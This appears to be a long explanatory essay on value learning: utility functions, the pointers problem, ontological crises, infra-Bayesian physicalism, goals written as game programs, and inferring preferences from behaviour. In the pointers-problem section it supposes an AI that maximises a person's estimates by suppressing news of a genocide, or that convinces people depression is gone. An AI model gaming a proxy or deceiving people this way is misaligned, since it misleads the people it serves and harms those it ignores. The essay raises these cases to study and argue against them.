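A reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argued that Demski had made the updating look too easy by choosing a convenient prior. In the reviewer's counterexample, a computer program is chosen at random by repeatedly tossing a fair coin. The button is pressed on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps, and is never pressed if the program runs forever.

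An agent could easily simulate this process. It could also calculate the probability of a press within the first n days by taking every program the coin could have produced, running each for n steps, and adding up the probabilities of those that stop. As n grows, the total rises towards the probability that a random program ever stops, which is called Chaitin's constant. No program can compute this constant to arbitrary accuracy, because there is no general way to tell how many of the remaining programs will stop later.

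If c is Chaitin's constant, the situation is worth 20c − 10 at the start, so its value is uncomputable too. It remains uncomputable as the days pass without a press. If hₙ is the probability of a press within n days, the chance of a later press after n days without one is (c − hₙ)/(1 − hₙ), and anyone who could compute this could use it to compute c.

The counterexample shows that attaching values to events doesn't guarantee that those values are computable. That also depends on the agent's beliefs, and the reviewer doubts that the values will often be computable when the underlying utility function isn't. An agent using logical induction could still act on an estimate of the probability of the button being pressed, but its values would no longer exactly agree with its prior, and its estimate wouldn't be guaranteed to approach the true probability.

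The reviewer also asked whether anybody needs uncomputable utilities. Theorists don't yet fully understand rational agents with computable ones, so generalising may be premature. But preferences like the one in the button example are not obviously strange. Someone might want her native language never to die out, and care just as much about its survival in the distant future as next century. Taken literally, her preference has the same structure as the one in the button example, since no finite stretch of history shows that the language lasts forever. She could make it computable by caring less about later centuries or by assuming that history will end by a certain date, but that would change what she wants or believes. It is hard to say whether people's actual preferences are definite enough for the difference to matter.

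Demski's other two points stand even if every utility function worth having is computable. He holds that an agent can have beliefs about events without first listing possible worlds, and that it can value events without first valuing worlds. A bounded agent has a more ordinary reason to do both, because it could never read a description of every particle in the universe, however simple its utility function. But Demski acknowledges that updating the values of events can become extremely hard if the prior is complicated.

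### Between an ordering and a goal model

Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. On this view, an agent has a collection of valuations, which it revises and makes more consistent over time. It doesn't compute them from a function over worlds, and Demski doesn't assume that they come from a structured goal.

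The view is still fairly close to the standard theory, because the agent can rank any two events it has valued, and in the ideal case it can rank every pair. According to a reply to a question about *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, the standard form of Jeffrey's theory assumes complete preferences, although Richard Bradley has studied incomplete attitudes in a similar framework. An agent that values events only as it thinks of them will have gaps in its ordering at any given time. These gaps are comparisons it hasn't made yet, whereas the diner's six pairs were unranked because her rules left them open.

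Ngo hoped that the parts of a world-model could resolve most of their conflicts locally, and Demski's agent can similarly correct its values for this week's press without checking them against everything else it cares about. But it doesn't represent how the parts of its goal are related. An architect could value "the tower is Gothic" at 3 and "the tower and nave are both Gothic" at 8, and use Jeffrey's rule to check whether these numbers agreed with her other valuations. She couldn't use it to learn that the second is better because the styles match, or to value a style she had never considered.

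Demski leaves open where the first valuations come from. If they came from a goal model, the architect would use her picture of the finished cathedral to value each event, and the averaging rule to check the results. They could also come from past rewards or other people's feedback. The theory applies equally to all of these, so an agent that satisfies it perfectly may or may not have a goal model.

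## When the world lacks what the agent valued: ontological crises

Jeffrey's theory allows Demski's agent to value a table without first describing it in terms of quarks. But the table is still part of the agent's picture of the world, which may leave out things that exist or contain things that don't.

### Ranking pictures of the world

Suppose an AI system tries to learn what a woman wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, there is a genocide in a remote country. Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that if the pictures don't show the killing, she will probably rank this world equal to an otherwise identical one without the genocide. If some pictures include news reports of mass graves, she will rank those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

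Suppose a peaceful world is worth 10 to her and a world with a genocide is worth 0. When she sees no graves, she is 99% sure the world is peaceful.

| World | What it is worth to her | Her estimate from the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No genocide | 10 | 9.9 |
| Unreported genocide | 0 | 9.9 |
| Reported genocide | 0 | 0 |

An AI that maximises her estimates gains as much from suppressing the reports as from stopping the killing, and suppressing them may be easier.

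Wentworth's explanation is that people's values are functions of latent variables, quantities in a world-model that we infer and never observe directly. We infer trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches our eyes, and we care about how those things really are, not just about our estimates of them. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if she will never find out whether the friend is. She can also value the happiness of people she will never think about. In Wentworth's model, a person fills in the details of her world-model only when she needs them, so her utility can depend on variables she never computes. To choose well, she only has to know how her actions would change her utility.

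But a latent variable may correspond to nothing outside the model. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, an AI can't give her what she wants, even by persuading her that the ghosts are happy. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's world-model, correspond to the latent variables in her model, and what "correspond" means. Ghosts probably don't correspond to anything, but Wentworth thinks trees do, because examining one tells you about others, and even an alien with a very different world-model could notice the pattern.

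Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions instead wouldn't be enough, because she can't work out all their effects and her world-model may be inaccurate. Some actions may not even fit into it, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's world-model.

None of this counts against utility functions as such, since Wentworth's imagined person has one and maximises its expected value. But the function's inputs belong to her world-model, so someone who has only her ranking of the pictures can't tell whether she was objecting to the killing or to the news reports.

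### What Demski separates

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski distinguishes several problems that people had treated as one when discussing Wentworth's post. The genocide example is partly about limited processing power. Nobody can inspect a whole universe, so a theorist has to explain what it would mean to evaluate a person's values more accurately than she can. Designers also can't write out everything people want, so they need a short instruction that gets a system to learn it.

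Behaviour may not be enough to learn people's values from, even with unlimited data. Armstrong showed that many combinations of values and irrationality fit the same behaviour, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, since a simple explanation can get a person's values exactly backwards. Savage's theorem gives a unique utility function, but only if the agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including many that make no sense. A system still learning people's values could also have an incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

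According to Demski, Wentworth's main concern was a mismatch of ontologies. An agent's ontology is the collection of things that its world-model contains. Even with an exact copy of someone's values, an AI can't work out what to do if those values refer to things that its own world-model lacks.

Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce one another. Suppose people could only think of depression as a single condition, while an AI understood all the connected phenomena but had no variable for depression. If people want to end depression, the AI shouldn't just convince them that depression is gone. It also shouldn't fall back on their cruder model, because that would make its help less effective.

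Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski worries that there may be no good translation, and would rather have the AI use models that people believe track what they care about. For example, most of us would trust an excellent psychiatrist over ourselves to judge how depressed somebody is. We would trust her because of what we believe about her training, her honesty and the success of her treatments. A ranking of worlds by how much depression they contain includes none of these beliefs.

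### When an agent replaces its own model

An agent can face the same mismatch on its own when it replaces its world-model with a better one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects, and its utility function would then have nothing to evaluate.

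An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers usually care about the world outside the agent. For example, an agent whose goal is to receive pictures of diamonds can hold pictures in front of its camera without making any diamonds.

*Ontology identification* uses maximising diamond as its example goal because diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei build an agent that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When the agent sees the results of nuclear physics experiments, its simplest explanation is that it lives in an atomic universe where an enormous computer is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what its camera shows. It then tries to maximise the amount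 of diamond outside the computer. Common sense suggests redefining a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, but according to the article, there is no known general formula for doing this.

Such crises can also happen without new physics. A bounded agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what they were really made of. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* therefore distinguishes not knowing what diamonds are made of from not knowing how to find them in the agent's model.

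### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc's method for resolving a crisis uses only the old utility function and the two world-models. Each model has a finite number of states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. For every state, the model gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe there and of where each action will take it. Both models must have the same actions and observations, but they can have different numbers of states, and the labels on the states don't matter. The method has five steps:

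1. Choose a map from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and another map from old states to new ones.
2. Translate a new state into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction for the action, then run the same test in the other direction.
3. Check that matching states lead the agent to expect the same observations.
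4. Measure all the mismatches by relative entropy, add them up, and adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps, improved them in small steps, and settled on different answers in different runs. This was the best result of ten runs, with the cells numbered from the left:

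| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

So the agent should walk to the new right end, which is surely what most people would expect.

The match is much rougher in the middle of the corridor. If the agent steps right from new cell 3, it reaches new cell 4. In the old model, it would start in cell 2 or 3 with roughly equal probability and end up in cell 3 or 4. Translating back gives only a 36% chance of new cell 4 and a 50% chance of the right end. No pair of maps could avoid all such errors, because the old model has too few states to reproduce the new one. These errors don't matter for an agent that values only the right end. But if its goal had been old cell 3, new cell 4 would have a utility of 1 and new cell 3 would have about 0.5, even though the agent never expressed a preference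 about being halfway between two cells.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to this kind of model, takes too much computation for large ones, and doesn't cover agents whose sensors change. Still, it resolves a small ontological crisis without using any information about why the agent wanted to be at the right end.

### Two robots with the same utilities

A reply to Ngo's *On Goal-Models* argues that an agent needs a goal model to handle ontological crises in general, though it may not need one in toy examples. If something the agent's values depended on turns out not to exist, the agent can use its goal model to see why the other parts mattered and so how to repair them.

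A small change to the corridor example supports this. De Blanc mentions another possible answer, that the agent should stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it expected, though he thinks this stretches plausibility a bit. But suppose one robot wants to stand at the right end to guard a door there, while another wants to stand exactly three steps from the left end, where a camera on the left wall can photograph it in focus. In the four-cell model, both robots give cell 4 a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, so they rank all the cells, and all lotteries over them, identically. In the five-cell corridor, the guard should stand in cell 5 and the other robot in cell 4.

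De Blanc's method sends both of them to cell 5. It has to match the old right end with the new one, because that is the only cell where the robot sees that it is at the right end. Matching the old right end with new cell 4 would predict an observation that the robot never gets there, and relative entropy penalizes that infinitely.

The house buyers' full orderings had always differed, so describing the outcomes in more detail would reveal the difference. Mentioning the door and the camera would not do the same for the robots, because in a four-cell corridor, standing three steps from the left end is the same as standing at the right end. The robots agreed about every outcome that their model allowed. Someone could have asked them beforehand what they would do in a longer corridor, and their different answers would have extended their orderings. But each robot would have had to work out its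 answer from its reason for standing there.

### Rescuing the utility function

The reply to Ngo refers to Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing fast particles doesn't give anyone a pleasant feeling of warmth, so some people conclude that heat doesn't exist and neither does anything they valued. Yudkowsky recommends concluding instead that heat exists and consists of this motion. By default, when we learn what something we value is made of, we should value that in the same way. Someone who preferred warm summers to cold winters should still do so after learning the physics.

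Yudkowsky offers this as advice about what to value, and he doesn't think consistency alone can justify it. A person who stops caring about warmth can be consistent, and so can one who values the motion of particles. Someone who is still confused could become either. He appeals to intuition to argue for valuing the motion of particles, because he thinks it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing.

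This default doesn't require much of a goal model. Like de Blanc's method, it finds whatever now plays the old role and transfers the value to it. The reasons for valuing the original thing matter more when several things could play that role. Yudkowsky supposes people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, then learned that the two are physically different. They might go on valuing both or change their minds about one.

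The diamond maximiser faces a similar choice about carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. In a model without neutrons, the maximiser could not have preferred one to the other. Once it learns about neutrons, it could count every nucleus with six protons as carbon, or exclude carbon-14. Both repairs fit its old ranking of worlds equally well. Carbon-14 should count if the maximiser wanted diamonds for their hardness, which depends on the bonds, but not if it wanted something that would last forever, because carbon-14 is radioactive and slowly turns into nitrogen. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Chimpanzees have some of the mental abilities that we value in people but not others, so redefining "person" in terms of those abilities decides how much chimpanzees matter.

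How an agent came to value something can matter too. Suppose people explained warmth by a fluid called caloric and came to believe that caloric made warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the closest thing to it, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky thinks it would be more sensible to go back to their original liking for warmth and start again from there. He says the same about someone who equated goodness with what God wants and then stopped believing in God.

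By contrast, Alice, in another of his examples, believes in private property and is disturbed to learn that everything she owns consists of atoms, some of which her body keeps exchanging with the air. But she didn't come to believe in property through a factual mistake, so she can restate her principle in terms of atoms. Whether an agent should restate a value or go back to what came before it depends on how the agent came to hold that value, which a ranking of outcomes doesn't record.

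But even a detailed goal model may not settle what to do. Demski develops Wentworth's ghost example by imagining someone whose main goal is to please her ancestors' ghosts, and who explains the importance of honesty and diligence by saying that they please the ghosts. If she learns that there are no ghosts, she could keep valuing honesty and diligence without that explanation. She could give up every value she had explained by ghosts and keep only pleasures such as beauty and dancing. Or she could try to work out which of her values she would have held anyway.

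Demski notes that if the agent's beliefs and values already cover how she would respond to a world without ghosts, an AI that has learned them faces no special difficulty. In effect, her preference ordering already includes such worlds. The hard case is when she doesn't trust her first reaction and would want help thinking it through. She can see from her goal model which values have lost their support, but not whether to abandon honesty or look for another reason to be honest, unless the model also contains a principle for making that choice.

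### Landowners and aeroplanes

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that preference is too thin a concept to define human values. He describes the standard concept as a black box that takes in the state of the agent and the world and outputs a choice. Because the box has no internal structure, it can't represent a drug addict's wish not to want the drug, and it gives no way to predict how people's values will develop.

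Some of Sotala's objections apply more to inferring preferences from choices than to preference orderings in general. In one experiment, children pointed to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and received the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the tray with five, although they understood the rule. Inferring their preferences from this choice would wrongly suggest that they preferred fewer treats, but someone who thinks of preferences as mental rankings wouldn't make that inference.

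Sotala's example of land ownership is closer to an ontological crisis. American law traditionally held that owning land meant controlling everything above it, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". Once aeroplanes were invented, this rule would have let landowners sue over every flight across the country. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed acceptable because it allowed air travel and did landowners very little harm. Someone who knew only that people preferred ownership to extend indefinitely upwards couldn't have judged whether the new rule was acceptable.

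A utility theorist can reasonably reply that most landowners never cared about the sky for its own sake. They wanted to build, farm and live in peace, and those preferences didn't change. A full ordering of outcomes, together with the facts about aeroplanes, could then justify the new rule. This works if the ordering includes flights and their effects, but the people who wrote the old law never had to rank those. The example shows that preferences between rules don't contain enough information to justify the new rule, though preferences between complete outcomes might.

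Control of the air above land and undisturbed use of the ground went together until aeroplanes separated them, though nobody had discovered that land didn't exist. Armstrong uses "model splintering" for the broader problem in which an agent moves from one imperfect model to another and its concepts, along with the goals it defined with them, break down. An agent may meet many such cases without having to revise its physics.

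Sotala proposes that human values are concepts covering situations in which we have previously received rewards, and that our feelings about those concepts record how valuable they are. These concepts could help people apply old values to new situations. Sotala cites the idea that sadness comes from judging that one has lost something valuable. A man who wanted to clone himself and thought he had lost the chance would therefore feel sad, although nobody has ever been in that situation. Sotala's theory still assigns values to things, but it also explains which new situations count as similar to old ones.

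*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the bolder claim that human values cannot be reduced to a single utility function, because the mechanisms by which organisms tell good from bad evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts. This is a good reason to expect that nobody could write such a function down, but it doesn't show that none exists, because a utility function can take context as an input.

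### Valuing computations

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel try to avoid ontological crises without giving up utility functions. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, utility depends on which computations the universe runs and on their results, not on physical objects. (They write it as a loss, which the agent tries to minimize.) Two theories of physics may describe matter differently, but the agent can consider the same list of programs under both, so its utility function remains defined when its theory of physics changes.

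A later post, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), explains what it means for the universe to carry out a computation, using 7 × 9 as an example. The universe has carried out this computation if only one answer is consistent with the physical facts, as when somebody enters 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. If nothing physical depends on the answer, the universe has not carried out the computation.

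This test makes sense only if the agent can be uncertain about the answer, and Kosoy says that ordinary probabilities don't represent the right kind of uncertainty. The theory therefore uses infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result. Kosoy says in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that she and her collaborators developed infra-Bayesianism to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses.

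To build a diamond maximiser in this framework, a designer starts with a theory of physics that defines diamond and writes a program to simulate that physics. The agent values simulated histories by how much diamond they contain, and a history counts as real if the universe carries out the computations that produce it. Suppose the program simulates chemistry and the agent later learns about quantum fields. If the behaviour of the fields still carries out the chemical computations, the diamonds are as real as before.

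In the original version, this considerably restricts what the agent can prefer. Kosoy and Appel found that its preferences had to obey a monotonicity principle, under which carrying out more computations can never make things worse. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that cares only about whether it sees a red room or a green room. Seeing neither must be the worst outcome and seeing both the best, so even an agent that hates the red room can't prefer seeing nothing. The principle also implies that no world can be worse than no world at all, and that for a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself can never be bad.

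People seem able to imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel call the result odd and suggest several responses, including that people are not perfect physicalists, that something is wrong with the theory, and that we should accept the principle. A year later, Kosoy still considered it the strongest objection to the theory.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing how the agent infers which computations the universe runs. Ruling out possibilities about the world can now add possibilities about which computations are running, which the earlier version did not allow. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix and expected that losing that restriction would make it harder for agents to learn. The later post acknowledges that there is still no proof that such agents learn well.

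In either version, the designer must also decide what "diamond" means. Kosoy and Appel say that one could define it by its everyday physical and chemical properties or by its molecular structure. These definitions might agree in our universe but differ in others, and they think there is no single right choice. They suggest that human preferences could work similarly, with a "theory of people" implicit in our brains in place of the theory of diamonds. The utility function is then much more than a ranking, because it contains a working model of the things the agent valued. For the two robots in the corridor, the designer would have to write one program that simulates guarding a door and another that simulates standing in front of a camera, and could not tell from the robots' identical utilities for the four cells which program belonged to which robot.

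## Goals written as programs: the games people invent

Kosoy and Appel have a designer write an agent's goal as a program. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, wrote programs for goals that ordinary people had made up. They recruited people online and put each in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks, furniture and other objects. Each participant explored the room, invented a single-player game for it and described the rules and scoring in writing. Participants could then try their game and revise it. The researchers contacted 192 people and kept 98 games, after removing duplicates and games that broke the instructions, were unclear or were too complex to model.

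Most of the games involved throwing, stacking or tidying things. Participants threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

Davidson and colleagues translated each game by hand into a small programming language adapted from one used in AI planning. Every program has a gameplay section and a scoring section, and can also have a setup and an ending. The researchers call the conditions in the gameplay section "preferences", but these are patterns to look for in someone's play, not rankings.

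### One game as a program

One participant's game has all four sections:

- Setup: a green golf ball stays near the door for the whole game, and the player puts at least one dodgeball near it.
- Gameplay: standing next to the golf ball and the door, the player throws dodgeballs into a hexagonal bin.
- Ending: the game is over when the player has thrown the same dodgeball more than once, or has thrown three different objects.
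- Scoring: each different object that she throws into the bin earns 10 points.

The language describes a throw as a sequence of stages. First, there must be a moment when the player is holding the ball in the right place. Then the ball must be moving while she isn't holding it. Finally, there must be a moment when the ball is in the bin and has stopped moving.

An interpreter steps through a recording of someone's play, tracks which stages each throw has completed and adds up the points. Suppose that four people play with three dodgeballs:

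| What the player does | Score |
|---|---|
| Throws all three from the door, and all land in the bin | 30 |
| Throws all three from the door, and two land in the bin | 20 |
| Throws one from the door into the bin, takes it out and does it again | 10 |
| Puts all three in the bin by hand | 0 |

The program gives every recording a number, so it ranks all possible recordings completely and transitively, with ties between those that have the same score. The first and last players both leave three balls in the bin, so a ranking based only on where the balls end up would have to rank them equally.

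In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, the preprint of the study, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) checked the translations by running every participant's recordings through all 98 programs. They found that 86 participants satisfied at least one part of their own game and 56 satisfied every part. This suggests that the programs captured much of what people meant, though a program that was too lenient would also be easy to satisfy.

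### A utility function with working parts

The table of scores is an ordinal utility function over recordings, and the program computes it. A goal can therefore have parts that fit together and still be a utility function. Different code could produce the same table, as with the two programs that sum whole numbers.

Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the standard view in reinforcement learning that every goal amounts to maximising future rewards. They find this definition insufficient both for people who specify goals for machines and for agents that set their own tasks, because writing or changing a goal requires knowing more than its scores.

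The points don't determine how a player treats risk. In the same game, with the same program, one player might prefer a guaranteed 20 points to an even chance of 10 or 30, while another who is trying to beat a friend's score of 25 would prefer the gamble.

The experiment also can't show that human goals usually come with scores, because its instructions required a scoring system. Davidson and colleagues point out that any goal can be scored by rewarding its achievement. Such a score may have only two levels, success and failure, as with the robot that has to deliver coffee. They also acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write an abstract goal, such as doing well in school, as a program.

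### Changing, combining and moving games

Someone with a table of scores for every possible recording could referee the game perfectly without seeing the program. But if the players decide to throw from beside the desk instead of the door, they can change the program's condition on where the player stands. With only the table, they would first have to work out from the scores that the door mattered, and then rescore the recordings.

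Combining games also requires access to their parts. Suppose a second game gives a point for each dodgeball that ends up on the top shelf. We could make a new game of throwing balls from the door onto the shelf by taking the starting position from the first game and the target from the second. Adding the two tables of scores would instead produce a game in which the player can earn points either way.

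The participants' games shared many parts. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures in the programs, treating "the player holds an object" as the same structure whatever the object was. The five most common structures accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 appeared only once.

A program can also work in a new room. The participants' rooms came in three versions with different toys, and the researchers could run any program on play from any of them. The dodgeball game refers to "a dodgeball" and "a hexagonal bin", so it can score play in any room that has these. A table covering only recordings from the old room would have no entries for the new one. A defender of orderings could ask for a table covering every possible room, but somebody would have to fill it in, most obviously by running the program.

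If the new room had a round wastebasket and no hexagonal bin, the program would fail too, because no throw could score. A child would probably use the wastebasket, since she knows the bin is there to catch balls. The program doesn't contain that reason, just as the utilities of the two robots in the corridor didn't include their reasons for standing in the last cell. Davidson and colleagues expect that goals in other domains would require changes to the language. They have since studied people's goals in a physics game, in *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (2025).

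### A system that invents games

Davidson and colleagues also built a system that writes new games. It needed a way to tell plausible games from nonsense, because the language allows rules such as "the bin is inside the ball". They described each game g by 89 features φ, including its length, whether it uses all the objects it mentions, and whether any participant had ever done what it asks. Its fitness is a weighted sum of these features:

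f(g) = θ₁φ₁(g) + θ₂φ₂(g) + … + θ₈₉φ₈₉(g)

To learn the weights θ, the researchers made 1,024 corrupted copies of each human game by deleting a random part and growing a random replacement. They then adjusted the weights to minimise

loss = −ln[exp(f(real)) / (exp(f(real)) + Σ exp(f(corrupted)))]

With one corrupted copy, the loss is 0.69 if the real game and the copy have the same fitness, and 0.05 if the real game's fitness is 3 higher. Once the real game is well ahead, widening the gap further lowers the loss very little.

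A corrupted game that still runs ranks every recording completely and transitively, so the completeness and transitivity axioms can't distinguish it from a real one. The fitness function has to detect other regularities in the goals people choose.

The system then searches for games with high fitness. It keeps an archive with 2,000 slots, each for a different mix of ingredients, such as kinds of throwing and stacking. Starting from random programs, it repeatedly alters a game or swaps parts between two games. It keeps the result if the matching slot is empty or holds a game with lower fitness. The search made about six million attempts, and half of the 2,000 final games had a higher fitness than the median human game.

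When the researchers stopped the system from swapping parts between games, fitness fell sharply. When they removed the features that record what participants had managed to do, the share of games in which each part had been achieved by at least one participant fell from 76% to 29%. So inventing a sensible goal for the room required some knowledge of what is possible there.

### Which games passed for human

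The human games filled only 47 of the 2,000 slots. Davidson and colleagues call a generated game "matched" if it shares a slot with a human game and "unmatched" if it doesn't. They asked 100 new people to rate games on seven scales from 1 to 5, without saying where each game came from. The analysis covered 30 games of each kind. These are the average ratings on five of the scales:

| | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
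|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The matched games did not differ significantly from the human ones on any of the seven scales. Raters found the unmatched games harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. In one unmatched game, the player throws golf balls into a bin and stacks blocks, then loses four points for every golf ball in the bin. This scoring rule is a valid utility function, but it describes an odd goal.

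The matched games were not just copies of the human games. In 23 of the 30 pairs, at most half of the recordings that satisfied some part of either game satisfied some part of both.

These results do not establish that the matched games were as human-like as the real ones. Even the real games averaged only 2.81 for human-likeness, and raters agreed very little (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which makes differences hard to detect. The language model GPT-4 had also rewritten the descriptions of all the games from their programs, which made the comparison fairer but may have made the human games sound less human. When the researchers compared games of equal fitness, the gap in human-likeness between human and matched games widened but fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

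Raters rated fitter games as more fun to play and more human-like, but less creative. The fittest were mostly simple ball-throwing games, which were common among the games participants invented.

### Two meanings of "generative model"

Davidson and colleagues' system is a generative model of goals because it produces games that somebody might want to play. When Ngo calls a goal a generative model, he means that the goal itself can produce examples of the world the agent wants.

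A game program can score a recording of someone throwing three balls into the bin, but it can't produce one, so it is not a generative model in Ngo's sense. To find a throw that works, the player also needs to know how balls fly and bounce. One could turn the scores into a preference prior, as with any reward function, but drawing good examples from it would still require a model of the room.

The architect could use her idea of a great cathedral to imagine a spire that suits the nave. With a scoring program, she would have to come up with the spire some other way and then score it. The experiment shows that people's goals can have reusable parts, but it doesn't show whether people picture what they want or mainly recognise it when they see it.

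### Values that behaviour has never shown

The participants told the researchers their goals, but an observer who has to learn someone's values from behaviour will see evidence of only a few of them. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls predicting the rest the value generalization problem. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, even though he has never seen the cousin avoid one.

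Statistics can solve some cases, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will like. But they are less reliable when someone's values depend on very personal circumstances, and they offer no precedents for a new technology or catastrophe. De Font-Reaulx, who first presented the argument at a workshop in 2023, thinks observers can do better because many of our values derive from others. He proposes that the value of an outcome o is

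V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Each impact is how much o raises or lowers expected value by changing the chance of another outcome x.

In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose she values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is −5 − (−20) = 15. If she were already immune, its value would be 0. An observer who sees her get the vaccine can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and then predict that she would rather not sit next to a colleague who has it, even if she has never faced that choice.

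Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring rewards from behaviour, could instead produce a model in which Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. That model explains her appointment equally well but wrongly predicts that she would want the vaccine even if she were immune.

De Font-Reaulx says a utility function can't represent the fact that Miriam values one thing because of another. This is true of a list of her utilities, which would include 15 for the vaccine but not the reason for it. But his own formula, combined with her beliefs, is a program for computing utilities, and it does contain the reason. If she stopped believing the vaccine worked, the program would give it a value of 0, while someone would have to correct the list by hand.

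He reports no experiment of his own. He relies on the observation that people routinely predict what strangers want, and on neuroscience studies that explain motivation by calculations of expected value. The scorpion example is weaker than it looks, because an observer could get the right answer by imagining a scorpion in his own bedroom. A better test would use people whose values or beliefs differ from the observer's, such as someone who keeps scorpions as pets. The neuroscience supports the claim that people work out some values from expected consequences, but it doesn't show how many things they value for their own sake.

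That number matters because an observer can't derive the basic values from anything else. De Font-Reaulx's list of things people value includes Liverpool scoring a goal. If a supporter wants this for its own sake, an observer can't work that out from facts about her health or career. His argument works much better for large catastrophes. These would damage almost everything a person might care about, so an observer can predict that she wants to avoid them without knowing exactly which values are basic.

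## Reading goals from the behaviour of trained agents

When an observer sees Miriam get vaccinated and infers that she wants to avoid the flu, the observer is assuming that she acts sensibly on her beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without some assumption like this, an agent's behaviour is compatible with any goal.

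### One behaviour, opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. Suppose a smoker buys cigarettes every morning. At least three combinations of planner and reward fit her policy:

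- She wants cigarettes, and her planner always picks the best action.
- She wants to avoid cigarettes, and her planner always picks the worst action.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same actions whatever the rewards are.

The first combination can use a reward function like Shah's, which rewards only what the agent does. The second reverses the sign of that function, so the same behaviour fits both a preference ordering and its opposite.

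People who know the smoker would probably say that she wants to quit but gives in to her cravings. Simplicity doesn't favour this explanation over the other three. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Since the two together determine the policy, that program can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. Each of the three odd explanations adds very little to the policy program, while the sensible one also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation gives another that is about as simple but has all her preferences backwards.

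Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

Watching the smoker for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows her whole policy. Her policy includes what she says about wanting to quit, so the three explanations fit those statements too. An observer who believes her is adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which can't come from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

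An observer can predict her purchases without choosing between the explanations, but a friend who wants to help her has to choose between them to know whether to hide her cigarettes or buy her more.

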